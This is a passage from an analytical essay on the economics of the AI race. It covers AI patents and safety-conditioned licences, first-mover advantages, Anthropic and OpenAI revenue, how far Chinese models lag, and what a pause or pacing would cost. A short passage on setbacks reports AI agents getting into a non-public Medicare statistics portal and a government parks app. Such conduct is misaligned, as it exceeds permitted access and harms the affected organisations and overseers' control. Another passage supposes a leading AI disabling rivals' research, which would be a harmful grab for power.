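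Patent counts are therefore a poor guide to who is ahead. WIPO counts 2,240 generative-AI patent families for Ping An, a Chinese insurer, and 1,144 for State Grid, a Chinese electricity company, compared with 1,083 for Google's parent company, Alphabet. DeepSeek would hardly appear in such a ranking, though it matched OpenAI's reasoning model within months. The 43,000 Chinese patent families are not evidence that China leads at the frontier, nor is OpenAI's short list evidence that it has fallen behind.

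Patent counts are a better guide to what large organisations want to sell than to who leads technically. Patent families on large language models rose from 881 in 2023 to more than 14,100 in 2025, as companies moved from older image generators to systems that work with text. The counts also indicate who would have bargaining power if patent disputes broke out.

### Whether patents could slow AI down

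The early history of semiconductors gives some reason to think that patents can hold back a technology like AI. Levin and colleagues note that the industry progressed very fast in the 1950s and 1960s, with each advance building on earlier ones, and suggest that strong intellectual property protection might have made such progress impossible. If the same is true of AI, developers owe some of their speed to the freedom to use each other's ideas, and enforcing patents on those ideas could slow them down.

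A chatbot combines many techniques, and different owners may hold patents on several of them. Economists call this a patent thicket, and it can force a company to negotiate with every owner before it sells anything. In practice, large companies in thickets tend to bargain. Cohen and colleagues found that 80 percent of computer laboratories that patented products did so partly to have something to use in negotiations, and 90 percent partly to prevent lawsuits. Two companies that could sue each other often exchange licences and carry on. A thicket therefore burdens most the companies with few patents to trade. These include OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as small competitors, which are less able to pay. Thickets are therefore likely to make the industry more concentrated, but may not slow it.

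Bargaining of this kind fails when the patent owner sells no product, because the defendant has nothing to threaten in return. Several recent cases come from owners outside the AI industry:

- Many Worlds 2T Innovations has sued OpenAI over five patents, as Quinn (2026), in *OpenAI Sued Over AI Patents Covering Retrieval, Personalization and Content Generation*, reports.
- Flinn AI Technologies, a little-known Texas company, sued OpenAI and Anthropic in Delaware on 12 November 2026, over five patents on attention, reasoning, retrieval, memory and autonomous operation. The details come from Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Flinn AI Technologies has sued OpenAI and Anthropic*, a post that credits its legal analysis to ChatGPT-6. Law360's *Anthropic Accused Of Infringing AI Attention Patents* confirms the suit against Anthropic.
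- The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has filed three suits against cloud companies since May 2026, two against Microsoft and one against Amazon, according to Robert (2026), in *Should we expect a wave of AI patent cases?*

The Flinn suits come closest to the core of the technology because they concern attention, the mechanism a language model uses to weigh the relevance of earlier words when predicting the next one. Nearly every leading model depends on it. The patents stem from applications dated August 2015 and January 2016, but researchers including Yoshua Bengio had published an attention mechanism for machine translation in September 2014. The defendants will probably argue that the idea was therefore already public. Whether that defeats the patents depends on the wording of their claims.

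MIT's latest suit concerns Adams Bridge, an open-source component that Microsoft designed to speed up encryption and uses in its data centres. The component was not designed to train models, so the suit has less to do with AI than it may seem. Patent lawyers quoted by Robert nevertheless expect a wave of cases over AI and data centres, like those over Wi-Fi and smartphones. They may be right about the number of suits, but patent suits can redistribute a lot of money without delaying the technology, and smartphones are a fair example.

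Some cases end quickly. MITII, a company unrelated to MIT, sued OpenAI in California in January 2026. PatSnap, a patent-data company, records that the case was dismissed after 119 days and that MITII can't bring the same claim again. Such dismissals can follow a settlement, so the outcome alone doesn't show that the claim was weak.

#### Legal limits on software patents and court orders

American law makes many AI patents vulnerable. In *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), the Supreme Court held that an abstract idea does not become patentable just because it runs on an ordinary computer. In *Recentive v. Fox* (2025), the appeals court for patent cases used the same reasoning to reject machine learning patents that only applied standard methods to a new kind of data. An inventor who improves the learning method itself may still get a valid patent. IPWatchdog notes that AI inventions remain open to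 such challenges, and a defendant can often raise them early, before the costly parts of a trial.

The owner of a valid patent would slow AI most by getting an injunction, a court order to stop using the patented invention. American courts granted injunctions almost automatically to patent owners who won their cases until 2006, when the Supreme Court ended that practice in *eBay v. MercExchange*. The owner must now show that it would suffer irreparable harm, that money would not be enough, that the hardship on both sides favours an injunction, and that an injunction would not harm the public interest. A company that lives by licensing its patents has trouble showing that money would not be enough, because it was seeking money from the start.

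A competing AI developer would have a better chance of winning an injunction than a patent owner with no products to lose, who will usually get only money. Google, for example, could argue that OpenAI was taking its customers by using its inventions. But Google also sells AI products, and its rivals or their partners could sue it in return. That risk gives the owners most likely to win an injunction a strong reason not to ask for one.

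A patent owner who sued to make AI safer might persuade a judge that stopping a dangerous system serves the public interest, but they would still have to prove irreparable harm to themselves as the patent owner, and danger to other people does not count towards that. A successful order would usually cover only the infringing method, so the developer could remove it or find a substitute.

#### What a royalty would do

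The usual result of a successful patent suit is payment, and the two-firm example from the patent-race models gives a rough idea of how much that could slow a race. If V is the part of the prize that the winner keeps after paying a royalty, each racing firm's success rate h satisfies

1.5h² − (V − 0.1)h − 0.1V = 0

Without a royalty, the prize V is 1 and the firms' rate h is 0.70. A royalty of 5 percent of the prize lowers V to 0.95 and h to 0.66, which lengthens the expected wait for the discovery by about two weeks. The royalty would have to take about 63 percent of the prize to lower h to 0.27, the rate the firms would choose together. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible because a modest charge on an enormous prize leaves firms with most of their reason to hurry. A royalty large enough to change the pace would work more like a tax on success, which a government could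 impose more evenly than a patent owner could.

#### Defensive patent pledges

Some companies have promised not to use their patents as weapons. OpenAI says it will use its patents only defensively, as long as the other party does not "threaten or assert a claim" against it. Musk's car company, Tesla, promised in 2014 not to sue anyone who used its electric-car patents in good faith. According to IFI CLAIMS, Musk told the television host Jay Leno that "patents are for the weak" and compared them to landmines.

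Such pledges remove what little power the developers' own patents have to slow AI development. A developer that kept its pledge could not stop a reckless rival from using its patented methods unless that rival sued or threatened it first. The pledges do not bind outside patent owners like Flinn, and PatentVest warns that a company could later use patents it had built up for defence to attack others.

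A pledge could work the other way if a developer licensed its patents for free, but only to companies that met a safety standard. Conditional licences have been tried in biology.

#### Licences with safety conditions

The Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts, owns important patents on the gene-editing method CRISPR. When it licensed the method to the agricultural company Monsanto in 2016, it prohibited three uses: gene drives, which spread an altered gene through a wild population; sterile seeds, which farmers would have to buy again every year; and tobacco products for sale. A private owner thus limited the use of a powerful technology without waiting for a new law, and could withdraw the licence if the company ignored those limits.

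The arrangement works because the Broad owns something that companies need and because a gene drive or a new seed is fairly easy to notice. But its reach is limited, because other institutions, notably the University of California, hold rival CRISPR patents, and biologists have found other gene-editing tools. The conditions also restrict what Monsanto may make but not how fast it may work.

The nearest equivalent in AI would be Google's patent on the transformer, the attention-based design behind today's language models, which the US patent office granted in 2019. Google could in theory license it only to developers that tested their models to an agreed standard before training larger ones. Rivals would probably challenge the patent's validity, change their designs to avoid its claims and file their own lawsuits. They would also object, with reason, to a competitor deciding how fast they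 may work, and antitrust authorities might agree.

Breaches would be harder to detect than in agriculture. Cohen and colleagues point out that patents protect processes less well than products, partly because infringement is harder to see. AI models are trained inside a company's own data centres, so the owner of a patent on a training method might have to sue to find out whether a rival was using it. Developers that release open-weight models can also attach conditions to their licences, and Meta's Llama licence forbids a list of harmful uses. Those conditions restrict people who use a finished model but do not slow the company building the next one.

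A safety licence would be most useful for a narrow technique that was dangerous, hard to replace and visible in the finished product. If a university patented such a technique and refused to license it without safeguards, it could delay commercial use in the countries where it had filed. Safety licences would be a weak way to slow AI development in general, because nobody owns a patent that every serious competitor needs.

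National borders weaken all of these methods. An American patent does not cover what a Chinese developer makes and sells in China, and most Chinese patents have no force in the United States. A patent owner who won in an American court would slow American developers but not their rivals abroad, which is what supporters of faster development fear from unilateral restraint. Even within the United States, the federal government and its contractors can legally use a patented invention without permission, and the owner can claim only compensation. A patent could therefore keep a company's chatbot off the market while a contractor kept using the same method in a military system.

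## What an AI developer gains by being first

If patents protect little in AI, premise 1 of the argument for speed holds only if a developer that gets ahead can profit from its position in some other lasting way. A first-mover advantage is a lasting gain from being first that later entrants cannot easily copy. A developer can earn a great deal from having the best model this month and still have no first-mover advantage, if customers leave as soon as a rival releases a better one.

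### Where first-mover advantages come from

*First-Mover Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988) reviewed the research on pioneering firms and identified three sources of advantage. The first firm may keep a technological lead because it gains experience sooner or wins a patent race. It may acquire scarce assets before its rivals. Its customers may also stay because switching suppliers would take time and money. Lieberman and Montgomery later added network effects, which make a product more valuable to each user as more people use it.

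Latecomers also have advantages. They can copy what the pioneer paid to develop, and they can wait to see which technology works and what customers want. A new technology may give them an opportunity to enter the market. Pioneers can also be slow to respond, because they have money tied up in old equipment or do not want to take sales from their own products.

*First-mover/pioneer strategies*, a 2012 handbook chapter by Lieberman and Montgomery, shows that the evidence is mixed on whether pioneers or followers usually do better. In money market funds, the first firm to enter held 29.2 percent of the market on average, the second 19.2 percent and the third 5.7 percent. But one large study found that pioneers earned higher profits than followers for 12 to 14 years and lower profits after that. Another, covering 36 product categories, found that 47 percent of pioneers failed, compared with 8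 percent of early market leaders. Lieberman and Montgomery dispute some of its classifications, such as counting Xerox as a latecomer to copying rather than the pioneer of plain-paper copiers. Even so, Lieberman now thinks that "on balance, first-movers don't do well", as he told the UCLA Anderson Review for *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*. Many studies leave out pioneers that went out of business, so they understate the risk of being first.

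Pioneers tend to do best where technology and markets change slowly. European mobile phone companies that led in the second generation of networks lost their advantage in market share and profit when the third arrived. Followers can overtake a pioneer most easily when products improve fast and customers broadly agree on what counts as better, which describes AI models fairly well. More encouragingly for AI developers, Samsung led several generations of memory chips in a row by reinvesting the high profits it made at the start of each one.

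### Knowledge, chips and staff

A technological lead lasts only if rivals cannot find out how the leader achieved it. Arbel and Tokson argue in *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (2026) that knowledge about AI leaks too easily for a lead to last. Google developed the transformer and published it in 2017, and OpenAI then used it to overtake Google. OpenAI was more secretive about its first reasoning model, but the release alone showed competitors that the approach worked, and they redirected their research towards it. Rivals can also use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic has documented distillation campaigns by DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers that involved more than 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

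Some technologies spread much more slowly. Arbel and Tokson accept that leads in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, which chipmakers use for their most advanced products, have lasted for decades. Those leads depend on factories, huge investments and skills that are hard to write down. A lead in AI might last if it depended on similar things, or if developers kept their best models to themselves, since nobody can distil a model they cannot use. A developer that did so would give up the revenue from selling access but could still use the model for its own research.

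*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) applies the point about scarce assets to AI. If hardware, data or research talent become scarce, a company that secures them early has an advantage. Revenue helps pay for these assets. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.3 billion and spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development (Herrera and Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). A company with more customers can therefore pay for better models, which bring in more customers.

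This loop would protect a leader only if followers had no other way to pay for computing power, and so far investors have funded them. OpenAI is losing money but has $130 billion on its balance sheet, according to a source quoted in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Investors can keep a follower competing for as long as they believe it may catch up.

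Shortages of computing power can also drive customers to a competitor. Asplund's *SOTA model nightclub hype cycle* describes how demand for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model outgrew the company's capacity, which led to worse performance and tighter usage limits. Customers moved back to OpenAI, which had new computing power on the way.

Anthropic has since committed to buying at least $475 billion of computing power from cloud companies. Buying early secures supply, but it is risky because Anthropic owes much of that money however little its customers use. If chips become cheaper or demand falls, a company that waited will be better off. The commitments also press Anthropic to move quickly, since it told investors that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet them. A company with such commitments may be unable to afford a long pause, even if it gains little by being first.

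Staff are harder to keep than computing power. A contract can reserve computing power for years, but researchers can resign and take much of what they know with them. For example, former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic.

User data would give the first developer a lasting advantage only if it improved models in ways that rivals could not match by buying data, hiring experts or distilling the leader's models. OpenAI has collected ChatGPT conversations since 2022, but rivals have caught up with its models. Records of AI agents doing long tasks inside companies may be more useful than chats and harder for a newcomer to get.

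### How easily customers can leave

Investors disagree about how easily AI companies could lose their customers. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) estimates that a lead on benchmarks, the standard tests of ability, has a half-life of six to 12 months, but argues that switching costs last longer. Its main example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which customers have built into the systems they use to test and release software.

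Anthropic's contracts suggest a weaker hold on customers. About 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and many of its contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand* (Forlini, 2026) reports that software engineers were increasingly using OpenAI's models after a series of price cuts. Anthropic now offers discounts to businesses that commit to a minimum spend over several years, which it would have less reason to do if they could not easily leave. In June 2026 it had about $10.8 billion of contracted work still to deliver, less than two thirds of its revenue in the following quarter.

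Switching costs would last if customers' systems came to depend on one model's peculiarities. But AI agents that write software could do much of the work of moving a customer to another supplier, so switching would become cheaper as the agents improved.

Arbel and Tokson find few network effects in AI. A chatbot's answers do not improve when the user's friends also use it. Advertising may be an exception, because a larger audience attracts more advertisers, and OpenAI has signed up 100,000 of them. OpenAI may also benefit from having the best-known name. Experiments cited by Lieberman and Montgomery found that consumers tend to prefer the pioneer's brand, and investors who spoke to Forlini thought ChatGPT's brand could bring OpenAI higher profit margins.

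### Three prizes

People who speak of winning the AI race may mean very different things. The smallest prize is a larger share of a market in which rivals stay in business. A larger prize is market dominance, where one company makes nearly all the sales and newcomers cannot dislodge it. The largest is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so great that nobody can contest it, whether by competition or by force. As Askell and colleagues summarise his reasoning, extremely fast AI development may widen the gaps between companies until the leader is far enough ahead in strategically important areas to undermine the others.

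A larger market share is reason enough for shareholders to want their company to hurry, since a few percentage points of this market are worth billions of dollars. It gives the public little reason to want speed, because much of what one company gains is business taken from its rivals. Dominance matters more to governments. The White House's AI Action Plan, which Arbel and Tokson quote, predicts that the country with the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards" and gain economic and military benefits.

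US Vice President JD Vance has warned that if America paused AI development, its people could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." His warning assumes that the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage, from which the loser could never recover. A developer that believes haste could cause a catastrophe, but hurries anyway for the public's sake, relies on the same assumption. Protecting its market share could not justify such a risk, but keeping a dangerous rival from gaining permanent control might. Evidence that AI companies make money by being ahead supports the shareholders' argument for racing, but not Vance's.

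### What happened after ChatGPT

OpenAI created the market for chatbots when it released ChatGPT in 2022. Anthropic's revenue was only $41 million in 2023, but it grew to $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025. It passed OpenAI's in the second quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (2026). The annualised figures in the table extend recent revenue to a full year. Most of them come from *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), but OpenAI's figure for the end of 2025 is Asplund's estimate. Forlini calculated Anthropic's third-quarter revenue from its share prospectus, and OpenAI's comes from CFi.CN's *OpenAI收入增长停滞 Anthropic展现盈利潜力* (2026).

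| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025, annualised | $9 billion | $20 billion |
| July–August 2026, annualised | $65 billion | over $40 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026, revenue for the quarter | about $17 billion | $10 billion |

When a customer buys through a cloud company, Anthropic records the whole payment as revenue, while OpenAI records only its own share for some of these sales. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) reports that OpenAI's method would lower Anthropic's figure by about 6 to 10 percent, which would still have left Anthropic roughly $20 billion a year ahead of OpenAI in the summer. The difference in profit is wider. CFi.CN reports that in the third quarter Anthropic had an adjusted operating margin of 15 percent, while OpenAI lost about $1.09 for every dollar of revenue.

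OpenAI's head start therefore did not give it lasting dominance, but it may still have been worth a great deal. OpenAI had annualised revenue of about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, and nobody knows how much it would be earning if another company had released the first popular chatbot. Anthropic may also have been first in a way that mattered more, since Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credits its lead largely to an early focus on business customers. But Lieberman and Montgomery warn that the benefit of moving early is hard to separate from the skill of the firms that do so, and Anthropic could owe its success in that market to either.

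The two companies split their combined third-quarter revenue about 63 to 37. This is almost exactly the split at which the two firms in the patent-race example choose the same speed they would have chosen if they had decided together. The example's numbers are invented, and profits are far less evenly divided than revenue, so the match proves little about how fast these companies should go. But the market is far from the winner-takes-all contest in the standard models.

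The top-ranked model has changed even faster. On 28 October 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on its index, while Google was still limiting access to selected users. Three weeks later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places, and another new Google model was third. A high rank does not guarantee sales. According to the *Wall Street Journal* report that Forlini cites, OpenAI's revenue hardly grew in the two months to the end of November, partly because GPT-6.2 disappointed customers.

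Customers in this market seem to choose whichever product suits them now and have only limited loyalty to the company that came first. A developer that paused would therefore probably lose customers quickly, which is a reason not to slow down. But it could win them back with a better model, as Anthropic won business despite being far behind, provided it still had the money and computing power to build one.

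### Whether AI has a finish line

Arbel and Tokson argue that "race" is the wrong word for AI development because it has no point at which anyone has won. Military and commercial abilities keep accumulating, rivals copy them, and a lead brings only a temporary benefit. The lack of a finish line removes the case for speed at any cost, but companies are still under pressure. Askell and colleagues wrote in 2019 that AI development might be a perpetual race to stay ahead, and that companies in such a race would have a reason to hurry, especially when the gap between them was small.

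The main reply is that recursive self-improvement may create a finish line after all. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's share prospectus to mean that recursive self-improvement is its core business plan, and that it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

Faster progress could turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose a follower develops along the same path as the leader, three months behind, and that a single number can measure capability. If capability doubles every year, the leader is always about 1.2 times as capable as the follower. If it doubles every month, the leader is 8 times as capable, though the lead is still three months. The ratio stays constant as long as the doubling time does. It keeps growing only if the doubling time keeps shrinking or the follower cannot take the same path.

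Arbel and Tokson doubt that progress will speed up so much. They expect diminishing returns, with chips, industrial capacity and electricity ultimately limiting progress. They also think competitors will catch up soon after their own systems begin to improve themselves. Events so far fit their view better than the alternative. Amodei dates an acceleration to about the summer of 2026, but the lead still passed from one developer to another that autumn. Several developers had capable research models at about the same time, so the acceleration did not leave one of them alone in the lead. That could change if a developer made a large advance and kept it secret.

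Even a follower that is certain to catch up might do so too late. A leader that was 8 times as capable for three months could try to disable its rivals' research in that time, and if it succeeded, its lead would not need to last. Arbel and Tokson recognise that a country could win permanently in this way, but regard such an attack as a moral and geopolitical catastrophe and doubt it would work against a nuclear power. Many of China's nuclear weapons systems are not connected to networks, so even a far more capable AI might be unable to disable them. A rival company would have less protection because it has no nuclear weapons, though it could ask its government for help.

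## How long a lead lasts and what a pause costs

Premise 2 of the argument for speed begins with the claim that a developer who slows down loses its lead. How quickly that happens depends on the kind of lead. A country can be ahead in the models its companies sell, in models they have not released, in computing power, or in how widely people use AI. A six-month pause in research could erase a lead in models but leave a lead in computing power intact.

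### Leads in released models

Leads are easiest to measure between models that anyone can test. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index from Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. For each major open-weight model, Raschka counted the days since the release of the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

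Part of this lag comes from the timing of releases. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the lag then grew by a day every day. Kimi had looked even closer at its launch on 23 October, when it scored 55 on another Artificial Analysis index (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon both scored 53. Five days later a new Google model took first place. American companies thus have even shorter leads over each other than over China.

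Other estimates differ because they use different tests or compare different groups. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of capability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on public tests with results on tests whose contents are secret. Two others estimate the gap between the countries as a whole: Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, by Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution, and *How to pace the US frontier*, from AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development.

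| Source | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best open-weight model with closed models | 3 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models with closed models, average since January 2026 | 4 |
| AISI | Two Chinese open-weight models with closed models, cybersecurity | 4–7 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight models with closed models, public tests | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight models with closed models, private tests | 8–10 |
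| AI Futures Project | China with the United States | 4–8 |
| Freedom Frequency | Chinese developers with American developers | 6–9 |

The larger gap on private tests suggests that some open-weight models do better on familiar tests than on new problems. The three-month figure may therefore understate how far ahead the American companies are.

Most of these measurements also show how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, but a lead is the time the follower still needs to reach the leader's current position. The two are equal only if the follower covers that distance as fast as the leader did. If the leader took three months and the follower works half as fast, the lead is six months.

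### Leads in unreleased models

Raschka notes that developers may have reached these scores earlier with private models. That doesn't change the lag if both sides hold their models back for equally long. But if an American company uses a model internally for four months before releasing it, and a Chinese company waits only one, a three-month lag between their releases means a real lag of six months.

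Outsiders rarely know these delays, so nobody can say with confidence how large the lead in unreleased models is. The delays also matter for the design of a slowdown. *America First*, an essay from August 2026, points out that a company can release new capabilities more slowly without slowing its internal progress very much. A company that delayed only its releases could keep most of its lead and would give rivals less to copy, but it would not gain much time to make its most advanced models safe.

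### Leads in computing power and use

Analysts usually compare computing power in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. As ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains, they divide the operations a chip can perform per second by the operations an H100 can perform per second. This makes old and new chips comparable, but it ignores differences in memory and in the connections between chips.

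Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch based this on satellite images, the site's cooling equipment and information about Huawei's chips. The site has about 170 megawatts of power for its computers and cost an estimated $6.4 billion. Epoch expects it to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

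For the two countries as a whole, Parrack puts the American advantage at about nine to one and Wang at about seven to one. *Recursive Self-Denial*, Rhodium Group's December 2026 study of American technology controls, starts from about six to one. It compares computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, a ratio of about three to one, but American chips are on average more powerful.

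China's models can be close behind despite this gap because training one excellent model takes only part of a country's computing power. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) notes that export controls, the American limits on selling advanced chips to China, affect a single training run less than they affect a whole industry. A country with few chips can still build a leading model but will struggle to run it for hundreds of millions of users.

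A lead in computing power survives a pause better than a lead in models. A rival can reproduce an idea in months, but it needs factories to make chips. A company that stops research keeps the chips it has and can buy more with the money it earns from existing models. IFP, an American think tank, suggests that pacing should move computing power from risky automated research to safety work and to putting AI to use, so the economic benefits would not be delayed.

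The lead in how widely models are used is harder to express in months. More computing power allows more use of AI models, but not necessarily American ones. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, describes how the infrastructure behind America's advantage also helps Chinese models spread. Developers elsewhere can download a Chinese model and run it on American chips.

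### Why pacing might be affordable

Parrack's analysis for the research organisation Forethought relies on the difference between a lead in models and a lead in computing power. Under pacing, a country gives up some of its lead in models but keeps its computing power, which helps it catch up later.

The calculation starts from the United States' nine-to-one advantage over China in computing power. The advantage is smaller between individual companies, and a leading American developer has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart. Research does not speed up in proportion, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the computing power might make research about 1.9 times as fast, if both companies have equally capable models.

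These numbers imply that research speed grows roughly with the square root of computing power. The American developer could match its rival's speed with 29 percent of its own computing power. With 57 percent, twice the rival's total, it would work about 1.4 times as fast as the rival and have 43 percent left for safety and security.

Parrack makes a similar calculation for deployment. If China has 1 unit of computing power and the United States 9, and China devotes half a unit to research, an American developer can match that with half a unit. That leaves 8.5 American units against half a Chinese unit to run AI in businesses and the military, a ratio of 17 to 1. Several rival American companies would probably each match China's research, which would lower the ratio. If five did, 6.5 American units would be left for deployment, a ratio of 13 to 1.

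The 1.9 figure is better read as a forecast, because the gap has not grown at the rate it implies. A leader that worked 1.9 times as fast as its rival would gain almost 11 months on it every year. On Epoch's index, open-weight models were three months behind on average in an earlier measurement and have been four months behind since January 2026. Either extra computing power speeds up research less than Parrack assumes, or Chinese developers make up the difference by copying. The advantage may still grow, because a company with more chips can run more AI researchers, but Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) described the effect of AI on AI research as perhaps noticeable and not yet decisive.

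#### Setbacks avoided

Parrack also argues that a steadier pace may lose little time because haste causes its own delays. By the autumn of 2026, failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had set OpenAI back by weeks to months. Its agents had also got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal and a government parks app in Australia, and OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by the agents.

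Suppose a company at full speed loses one month in four to such setbacks. Over a year it makes nine months of progress, while a company that works at 80 percent of full speed and has no setbacks makes 9.6. A company at half speed with no setbacks would keep up only if setbacks took half of the faster company's time. Parrack's examples come mainly from one company, and a slower company may have accidents too, so the examples support a mild slowdown much better than a deep one.

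### What a slowdown costs

Measuring progress in months of the follower's normal work shows how fast restraint uses up a lead. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and works at half the follower's speed for eight months. It advances by four months while the follower advances by eight, so its lead shrinks from six months to two.

The leader then returns to full speed and works 1.9 times as fast as the follower. It gains 0.9 months on the follower every month, so it regains the lost four months in about four and a half. A little more than a year after it first slowed down, it is six months ahead again.

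Half speed here means half of the follower's speed. If the leader normally works 1.9 times as fast as the follower and slows to half its own normal speed, it still works at 95 percent of the follower's speed and loses less than two weeks of its lead in eight months. It also gives up the 7.2 months it would have added to its lead at full speed, which someone who wants the largest possible lead will count as a loss.

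A lead of L months lasts L / (1 − s) months if the leader works at a fraction s of the follower's speed. A six-month lead therefore allows either a complete pause for six months or work at half speed for a year. Actual plans for restraint are much shorter. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic will delay the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. A six-week delay would use up at most about a month and a half of a lead.

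#### If the follower copies

A follower that depends on the leader's work slows down when the leader does. AI developers copy each other quickly. Epoch reports that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

Epoch roughly estimates that distillation can reduce the computing power a follower needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold. It works less well for much smaller models. DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8 percent on a mathematics competition, while distilled versions with 32 billion and 1.5 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent and 28.9 percent. A follower also has to train its model by trial and error to make it reason well across many kinds of task.

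The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely, although it is only four to eight months behind. If the gap is six months, the middle of that range, Chinese developers would be working at half their normal speed while catching up. This implies that about half of their progress comes from American models and methods.

A share of copying c increases how long the lead lasts to L / ((1 − s)(1 − c)) months. The table shows the effect on a six-month lead.

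| Leader's speed compared with the follower's normal speed | Follower works independently | Half of the follower's progress comes from copying |
|---|---|---|
| Complete pause | 6 months | 12 months |
| Half speed | 12 months | 24 months |
| Three-quarters speed | 24 months | 48 months |

The more a follower copies, the less a leader loses by slowing down and the less it gains by speeding up. In the earlier example, a follower that copies this much advances only six months during the eight-month slowdown, so the leader keeps a lead of four months instead of two. When the leader speeds up again, copying helps the follower keep pace, so the leader gains only 0.45 months on it each month and still needs about four and a half months to regain the two it lost.

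How much Chinese developers copy is uncertain. The Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) argues that Kimi K3.1 Pro disproves the idea that Chinese models depend entirely on distillation, because Moonshot improved it after American companies had strengthened their defences. The argument has some merit, but Moonshot could have collected useful data before then. In November 2026, The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reported that American companies and the US government were clamping down on methods that Chinese developers had long relied on. If Chinese progress now slows sharply, copying was probably important.

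#### If somebody steals the model

Theft can remove a lead in models immediately. If a rival steals the leader's newest model and the methods behind it at the end of the eight-month slowdown, the two-month lead falls to zero. The leader still has more chips, and at 1.9 times the rival's speed it would need almost seven months to rebuild a six-month lead.

A leader that had worked at full speed throughout would have been about 13 months ahead, but theft would have erased that lead too, and the rival would have obtained a more capable system. Parrack writes that American developers are not on track to protect themselves against a determined state and would probably need help to do so. The AI Futures Project therefore thinks that slowing capability research while rushing to improve security could leave the United States with a larger lead later. That depends on companies using the time to improve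 security, because a slowdown also gives spies more time.

### Three ways the plan could fail

Parrack considers three objections to the claim that the United States can safely pace AI development: China might pool its computing power when American companies cannot, export controls might fail, and the United States might lose its lead by accident.

#### China pools its computing power

The 3.5 to 1 advantage is between the leading American company and one Chinese company. If the Chinese company has less than about 29 percent of China's computing power, a national project that combined all of China's computing power would have more than the American company. The American research advantage would then disappear, even though the United States as a whole would still have nine times as much computing power as China.

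Pooling would require a large sacrifice from China, because chips used for a national research project could not serve businesses or the military. The American government could respond by helping its companies pool their resources. If both countries pooled everything, the square-root rule would make American research three times as fast. But American companies are competitors, and bringing them together would take time and raise antitrust problems. The objection is therefore strong against a slowdown by one company and weaker against a national policy that includes a plan for pooling.

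#### Export controls fail

American chips already reach China despite the controls. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power of more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up there, almost nine times the power available to the chips at Horinger. Chinese firms have also rented American chips in other countries, a practice the US Commerce Department restricted in November 2026.

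In Rhodium Group's model, the American advantage doubles from 6:1 to 12:1 in 2027 if the United States enforces its controls strictly. If it allows more access in exchange for other benefits, the advantage falls to 5:1 or 3:1 by 2030, depending on how many chips China can make itself. The next table applies these ratios to Parrack's estimate, assuming that companies keep their current shares of each country's computing power.

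| American advantage in computing power | Research speed of the leading American company relative to its Chinese rival | Time to regain four months of lead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 1 | 2.2 | 3.3 months |
| 9 to 1 | 1.9 | 4.4 months |
| 5 to 1 | 1.4 | 10 months |
| 3 to 1 | 1.1 | about 4 years |

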